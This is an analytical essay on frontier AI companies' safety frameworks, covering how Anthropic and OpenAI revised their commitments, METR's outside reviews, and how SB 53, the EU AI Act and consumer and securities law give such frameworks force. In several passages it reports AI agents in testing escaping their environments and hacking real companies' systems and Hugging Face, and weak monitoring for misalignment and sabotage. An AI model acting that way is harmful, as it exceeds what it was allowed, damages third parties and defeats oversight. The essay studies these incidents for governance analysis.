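Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a case from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it had not done so in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website left out the removal of this promise, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page showed it. Anthropic later added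 that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4, but the 2023 policy had also promised tests for warning signs.

Anthropic changed the rule about seven months before it mattered, which is much better than changing it on launch day. It didn't hide the change, but an outsider had to remember the old promise and look for the change.

### Whether companies did what they said

Nobody has scored all the frameworks on whether companies follow them. The closest study covers eight older promises that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, such as testing models for dangers and protecting the weights of unreleased ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and tried to answer them for all 16 companies that eventually signed.

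For example, a promise about research on risks to society became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company earned the point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The average was 53. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to show anything. The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They may have behaved better than the other companies, or they may just employ more people to document what they do.

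The worst results were on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. This promise is the closest to the purpose of safety frameworks, but low scores are also least informative here. Companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, so a zero means that the researchers found too little evidence, not that they found a broken promise.

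A high score needs the same caution. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. That is fair to the companies, since each controls its own score, but it also means that the scores depend only on what each company discloses about itself. OpenAI's 83 percent mostly reflects how much it published. Press reports about the agreements that kept its departing staff silent until 2024 could not have lowered that score, whatever they imply about how far OpenAI empowered its safety teams.

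Wang and colleagues want companies to report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. The last point seems to me the hardest to satisfy. It matters because a company that promises only what it already does can keep every promise without changing anything.

### Whether the company's own risk assessment is right

Neither study could show whether a company is right about the danger, because most of the evidence is on the company's own computers. Anthropic has let METR look at some of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it read the unredacted text of both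 a February version and a revision that Anthropic sent in March.

By May, METR had objected that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things badly. METR also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

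Anthropic published its next Risk Report, which was 186 pages long, in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters and revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, but it also means that the earlier rating was too favourable for reasons that no reader of the earlier report could have discovered.

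In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but more because the models were not yet capable enough than because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

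This "low" is much less reassuring for the bank than the one in Anthropic's report. If the models are safe because they are weak, the bank can't count on them staying safe as they improve.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the Risk Report. Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that they could report incidents and check whether the company followed its safety practices. By mid-October, Anthropic had given such access to a METR team of six.

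An outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in a set of transcripts that its search had missed, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

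### The threshold in November

On November 5, METR released its most ambitious work on Anthropic so far, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes mainly that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

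The estimate relies largely on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

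METR also compared the public August Risk Report with the private version and thought the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the difference. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the same material that one indicator implied 1.97. "Less than two" was a defensible description, but "about two" would have told readers more.

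The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. The threshold applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 10, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

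The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the outside finding changed how Anthropic applied its rule. Ajeya Cotra of METR had read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold "has already been crossed", as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's declaration followed within days.

But Anthropic already had the data, because METR had got it from the company. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on the day METR published that a report on where the company stood against its policy would follow within weeks. So Anthropic was probably reconsidering the matter before outsiders could read METR's findings. Anthropic also had a separate reason to be careful in that document, because misleading investors can have legal consequences.

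Anthropic did not adopt Cotra's reading either. It based its declaration on expected progress and left open whether current models had already crossed the line. It may have had an honest technical reason. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That is below two, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be above it. A company that wanted to avoid admitting that its August wording had been too mild could have made the same choice.

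METR may have made it harder for Anthropic to postpone the declaration, but the order of events doesn't establish that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Outsiders benefited more clearly from the comparison between the two versions of the August report, because without a reviewer who had read both, they wouldn't have known that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public.

### What Anthropic removed

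METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material.

This arrangement protects the verdict, but the public cannot check it. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own staff disagreed, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster, worsening the danger that worried METR. He also mentioned that the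 information was commercially sensitive.

Developers have a good safety argument for redacting their reports, but they also have a commercial one, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing text each explains. One remedy would be to let a second reviewer with no stake in the developer's sales read the full report and judge only whether the redactions were necessary.

### Who reviews for whom

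Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

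METR's record partly answers the first charge. It accepts donations but isn't paid by the companies, though they give it access to models and let it use them for free. It has also publicly told Anthropic that one Risk Report didn't support its conclusion and that another understated the pace of research. A captured reviewer would probably have been less critical. Hardly anyone understands this research well without having worked or socialised with the people who do it, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave nobody qualified. Still, friendship can affect which questions a reviewer thinks to ask, and published disagreements don't show which questions were missed.

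The size of the team is a more obvious problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading, but he would still rather have them there. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would copy the arrangement.

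More money and staff could fix the numbers, but METR would still be there by invitation. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome finding, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Ending access would embarrass Anthropic, which matters more while investors and journalists are watching. Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of its technical contact for METR won't have encouraged them, whatever the reason. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could survive losing one company, but it has reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

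### Who decided that the risk was acceptable?

One objection is that a company has no democratic authorisation to decide how much danger the public should accept, and that better testing can't provide it. Even if METR is right that the risk from a new model is low, someone still decided that it was low enough. If the model helps to start an epidemic, most of the people who fall ill will never have bought the product, owned shares in the company or had a vote on the framework.

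The objection holds even if the company's experts know far more than anyone else. Raz's argument for deferring to a committee worked because the committee was better at judging whether a filter was good enough for an agreed purpose. Experts may likewise be better at telling a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but that doesn't make them better at deciding whether other people should bear either risk in return for faster medical research or a more profitable company. No framework in SaferAI's study came close to defining a tolerable level of risk, so the public has no stated level to dispute.

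The best answer is that the framework doesn't give the company its power, because the law already lets it build and release most models without one. If Anthropic dropped its policy, its decisions would be no more democratic, and they would be harder to predict. Until a legislature sets the limit, somebody has to decide, and it is better to decide by a published rule that people can criticise. A company can also ask governments to take over. In a reply that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says he publicly called in June for the government to have the power to block model releases. His critics answer that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have made that power very hard to use, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the bill better.

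This answer works when a framework makes a company more careful than the law requires, since a company needs no mandate to hold back its own product. It works much less well when a company cites its framework to justify a release or to argue that governments need not intervene, because the company is then using a rule it wrote for itself to decide what other people must put up with.

American voters did not settle the matter by electing an administration that encourages AI companies to police themselves. People in other countries had no vote, and Americans voted without the evidence that Anthropic later kept out of METR's study. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants legislators to use that power to read the full report. They could do so behind closed doors, so that officials whom the public can vote out would see the details without Anthropic's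 rivals learning them.

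## When does the law give a voluntary framework force?

Congress had passed no general AI safety law by December 2026, so anyone trying to hold a company to its framework has to rely on state law, European law, or older rules against deceiving customers and investors. Some of these laws require a company to follow what it wrote. Others apply only if the text misled somebody, which leaves the company much freer to drop a promise openly.

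### California's duty to comply

California's SB 53 is the law that most directly makes a framework binding. A large AI developer must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. But the law doesn't specify what the thresholds or safeguards must be.

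A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The maximum is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties can't. The duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue and is unlikely on its own to stop an important launch.

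SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how a developer manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule can apply to statements outside the framework, such as those in a blog post.

In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." They then have to follow those rules. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. The framework names four categories of risk: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It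 defines three risk tiers for every category except harmful manipulation, which OpenAI is still working out how to assess. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. It told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied.

The outcome of the dispute could depend on OpenAI's exact wording. OpenAI wrote that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described those for loss of control as largely exploratory, so it can argue that it never promised a tier for every model. It has a good answer on hacking because the highest tier closely matches the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, and it had publicly classified Astra as Critical.

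Loss of control is a harder case for OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework has no category for it, but OpenAI states without qualification in the newer document that it currently estimates how severe and how probable these risks are. SB 53 requires a developer to report the results of such assessments when it releases a new model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary of its estimates, unless it never made them, in which case its statement looks false.

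The Midas Project can't take this to court under SB 53, and the attorney general had announced no penalty under the law by early December.

In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban, so large developers will be held to the limits they set in their own frameworks, which they must publish and follow. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

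### European duties

In the European Union, a company's main duties come from the AI Act, so it can't remove them by editing its framework. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories write a safety framework, submit it to the European Commission, and commit to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

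Each company proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Even so, this commitment resembles the general promise to pause that Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so Anthropic apparently still owes European regulators something close to that promise.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

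The Commission may have trouble with the cases, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant to test its models on Hugging Face, so it isn't obvious whether this helps the Commission or OpenAI.

### Broken promises as deception

Consumer-protection law can apply to any public statement, including a voluntary framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has used this test for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. However, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception and has to obtain an order, then fine the company if it violates that order.

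The states have been more active. On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite having assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these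 were incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would add up to SB 53's $1 million, and California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. No court has ruled on the allegations.

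Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, because the danger it poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had never published a framework could face it too.

Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The attorney general's office accuses them of "falsely assuring users" that ChatGPT was safe. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than catastrophic risks, but it relies on the same basic idea.

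Private groups can sue in fewer circumstances. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September. The group argues that OpenAI violated a state anti-hacking law and that the Unfair Competition Law allows the group to sue over the violation. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The group says that, to its knowledge, no AI has hacked it, so it may have to argue that it spent resources responding to OpenAI's conduct.

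SB 53 has a smaller role in this lawsuit than some coverage suggests. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* connects the law to the argument that OpenAI can't escape liability by claiming that its agents acted on their own. That rule most likely comes from a different California statute, AB 316, which doesn't address safety frameworks.

The risk of deception claims can discourage companies from making specific safety promises. Courts tend to dismiss vague boasts such as "we take safety seriously" because no reasonable person relies on them. A precise promise about when a company will hold back a model is much easier to prove false, so a careful lawyer may advise against making one.

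### What investors can claim

Securities law became relevant when Anthropic filed a prospectus that describes its safety policy. If the company sells shares using a materially false or misleading registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus), buyers can sue for their losses under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also act. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate about matters such as its November declaration that it had met its threshold for automated research.

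The filing doesn't prevent Anthropic from changing the policy, however. A description that was correct when filed doesn't become false if the policy changes a year later. Warnings also reduce the risk of misleading anyone. Duball, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic has told investors it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Investors also care about different losses than the public does. If Anthropic broke a safety rule to release a very profitable model, its shares might rise, and investors would have no losses to recover unless something later went wrong.

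### One broken sentence

Suppose a company states in its published framework, "We will not release a model with High hacking ability until its misuse filter has passed our tests." The filter fails on Friday, but the company releases the model on Monday.

| Who could act | What they would have to show | Would amending the sentence on Saturday help? |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 (New York's could use the RAISE Act from January 2027) | The sentence was part of the framework that the law requires, and the company broke it. | Probably, if the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. |
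| The European Commission, under the AI Act | The company failed to manage a systemic risk. Breaking its own framework would be evidence of this. | Not much, because the duty to reduce the risk remains. |
| A state attorney general or a customer who lost money, under consumer-protection law | The promise was misleading. | Only if people learned of the change before they relied on the promise. |
| Buyers of newly issued shares, under securities law | The prospectus was materially misleading when the company sold the shares, and they lost money. | Only if the company corrected the prospectus before selling. |
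| A state attorney general, under public nuisance law | The release endangered the public. | No. |

The 30-day rule in SB 53 leaves a large gap. The company could change the sentence on Saturday, release the model on Monday and explain the change in the following month. Fuller would have called this a failure of constancy, but it seems to be legal. OpenAI gives itself the same 30 days in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

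The gap has limits. If the company follows the new sentence but leaves the old one on its website, the attorney general can argue that the company is misleading the public about its compliance. The amendment also has to go through the company's own procedure, so an announcement by the chief executive may not be enough. And an amendment wouldn't undo a violation that happened before it.

### Why the companies keep two documents

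The law gives a sentence force only if it is in the document the law covers. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. GovAI noted that Anthropic likewise published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. GovAI also pointed out that the companies' voluntary frameworks had served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules.

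OpenAI gives a reasonable explanation for having two documents. It wants to use the Preparedness Framework to develop the science of managing severe risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. The two documents also define harm differently, since SB 53's definition of a catastrophe covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies.

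But the legally enforceable document is weaker on the points most relevant to the events of 2026. It applies to released models, and "in some cases internally" to risks from models that get around oversight. It omits the Preparedness Framework's rule to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level. OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model during testing, so it isn't clear that the document would have covered it.

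Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has made a similar complaint about Anthropic. In a critique that thezvi summarised, he called the company's compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages risks from internal use, but a company can describe a process without accepting any limit. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

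Amodei has a point. In the RSP's first year, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and admitted it. If every such lapse could count as a legal violation, the company would have good reason to stop setting itself deadlines. But that flexibility also makes the voluntary document less reliable. It lets Anthropic win public trust with the RSP's more ambitious promises while accepting legal responsibility only for the more modest ones.

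SB 53's ban on misleading statements also applies to voluntary policies, so the separation isn't complete. OpenAI has written that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". If it secretly ignored the Preparedness Framework, it would not automatically have broken the duty to comply, but the attorney general could quote that line as evidence of deception.

### "Morally binding"

The federal government chose a much softer approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Other reports probably mean the same pledge when they refer to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, and keep models from hacking systems without permission. They also agreed to outside evaluations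 and to have an independent board committee review internal reports on their controls.

Some of this is more specific than what California's SB 53 requires. The law makes developers describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't make them hire any. But the White House announced no way to enforce the commitment. Duball reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, which has the most experience with companies that break public promises.

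The companies' leaders made the pledge in public, next to the president, so a company that ignored it would be embarrassed. A state could also treat the pledge as a statement to consumers and sue a company that signed without intending to comply. But the pledge doesn't require companies to publish evidence, so the state might struggle to find out whether a company had done this.

### Do legal duties make companies promise less?

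A law that punishes companies only for breaking their own rules gives them an incentive to write weak ones. The tiers that OpenAI uses "where appropriate and practicable" and the separate compliance frameworks look like products of this incentive. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. The company said it would lose too much by stopping while its rivals went on, which is a more convincing explanation than the law's incentive, because its compliance framework would have let it keep the old promise without making it subject to SB 53's duty to comply.

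SB 53 makes a weak promise harder to abandon quietly. In May 2025, Anthropic could omit the removal of its ASL-4 promise from the main list of changes on its website. It now has to publish a justification for any material change to its compliance framework. A developer also can't withdraw its framework altogether, because the law requires it to have one.

Companies would gain less from vague commitments if legislators set minimum requirements. The European rules come closest to this, since even a company that promises very little has to manage systemic risks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, included outside audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener left them out of SB 53 but predicted that they could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order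 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Congress may override state AI laws such as California's SB 53. Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Anthropic says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. According to thezvi, however, the draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 would have displaced significant parts of state law. If Congress passed a similar bill that didn't require companies to follow their published frameworks, a company could again break its framework without violating any law written to enforce it.

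## Do the promises hold under commercial pressure?

A company may keep a safety promise it is legally free to drop if dropping it would hurt the company more than help it. Game theorists have studied what makes such promises believable. They usually assume that people pursue only their own interests, so their theories are a useful check on a company's claims of good intentions.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that you can make yourself more credible by giving up some of your options. In one example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, holding out for a higher price is pointless.

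An AI company could bind itself in a similar way by depositing a few billion dollars with a trustee, who would give the money away if the company trained a dangerous model without the promised safeguards. Neither the RSP nor the Preparedness Framework includes anything like this. Anthropic's board can amend the RSP, and OpenAI's leadership can amend the Preparedness Framework, so both companies have kept the kind of option that Schelling's buyer gave up.

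That leaves reputation. In "Corporate Culture and Economic Theory" (1990), the economist David Kreps argued that a company can have selfish reasons to be trustworthy, because people who see it abuse their trust won't deal with it on the same terms again. No contract covers every situation, so a company may benefit from being known for a principle it applies in all of them. But this works only if outsiders can see whether the company applied the principle. If it promises only to act responsibly, hardly anything it does will clearly break the promise, so concern for its reputation gives it little reason to keep it.

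### When is a promise worth keeping?

Kreps's idea fits into a simple model. Let V be what a company gains each period from being trusted, for instance through easier hiring and friendlier regulators. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the company gives to the next period compared with the present one. Let p be the chance that outsiders notice a broken promise and stop trusting the company for good.

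A company that loses everyone's trust loses δV in the next period, δ²V in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). It will therefore keep its promise as long as the one-off gain from breaking it is at most

p × δV/(1−δ).

Suppose V is 10, δ is 0.8 and p is 0.5. All future trust is then worth 40, and a company that breaks its promise has an even chance of losing it, so the limit on the gain it will resist is 20. It will keep its promise if breaking it would gain 15, but not if it would gain 30. Closer scrutiny that raises p to 0.75 lifts the limit to 30. If the company is less patient, with δ at 0.5 and p back at 0.5, the limit falls to 5 and it will break its promise even for a gain of 15.

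These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured V or δ for an AI company, but the model suggests why AI is a hard case. A company that expects the race to be decided within two or three years has little reason to care about its reputation ten years from now, so its δ is low. Much of a framework also concerns conduct inside the company, where outsiders may never notice a breach. And the gain from breaking a promise to wait is largest when a rival is about to pull ahead.

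People may also forgive. If trust returned after three periods, the company in the first example would lose about 19.5 instead of 40, and the limit would fall to just under 10.

The model leaves out sincere belief. Executives who think an AI system could help kill thousands of people have a reason to hold it back regardless of what outsiders think of them. Staff who treat the framework as binding may also refuse to help break it. Such motives raise the limit, perhaps by a lot.

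It also leaves out that a company can change its promise openly. Suppose the company would lose 2 in every later period by doing so, because people would be disappointed but give it some credit for honesty. At a δ of 0.8, those losses add up to 8. A company tempted by a gain of 15 would not break its promise, since the expected loss is 20, but it would come out 7 ahead by amending the promise first. On these assumptions, companies will drop costly promises by amending them more often than by breaking them.

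### The pause promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation. "Implicitly" is an odd word for such an important commitment. When Anthropic announced the RSP in 2023, it called its commitments a "current best guess" but also compared them to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling their products.

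GovAI explains that the original 2023 RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause. It could now lower its safeguards if any other developer, not just a bad actor, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, it said it would put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, so few people outside the field are likely to have noticed the change.

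The same revision made the policy more flexible in other ways. Originally, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that called for more testing, explaining that it had set the threshold before it understood the threat well. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic noted that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers, but an outsider can check a test result much more easily than an argument.

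Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance and added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research into two levels.

The change in May looks worse. On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only insiders working for a state. About a week later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard. It argued that ASL-3 was mainly meant to prevent large numbers of people from using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is decent, but Anthropic could have made it just as well the previous October. The change also settled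 the staff disagreement that Karnofsky described, in favour of the reading that was easier to meet.

Even at its strictest, the policy did not always require Anthropic to stop completely. Under the 2025 text, if Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it was to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. A company in a hurry might have adopted interim measures it considered acceptable instead of stopping.

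### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It deleted the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It moved its most demanding security goal, protecting model weights against state-level attackers, to a list of recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. If a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so it was already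 doing much of what the threshold would have required, but it removed the obligation when it was most likely to apply.

Anthropic also removed references to hacking, which it had never made a formal category. GovAI guessed that the company no longer expected hacking to cause a catastrophe. That may be right, but the omission became harder to defend in July, when Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

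Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and the channel for anonymous complaints, and promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It added Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a category for AI systems that might sabotage the company's own work. It also promised an outside review of any Risk Report that covers models past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions.

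GovAI noticed a less obvious change in the policy's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if its competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its competitors are careful, or if it has a clear lead. So when nobody knows how careful the competitors are, the policy now favours weaker safeguards than it did before.

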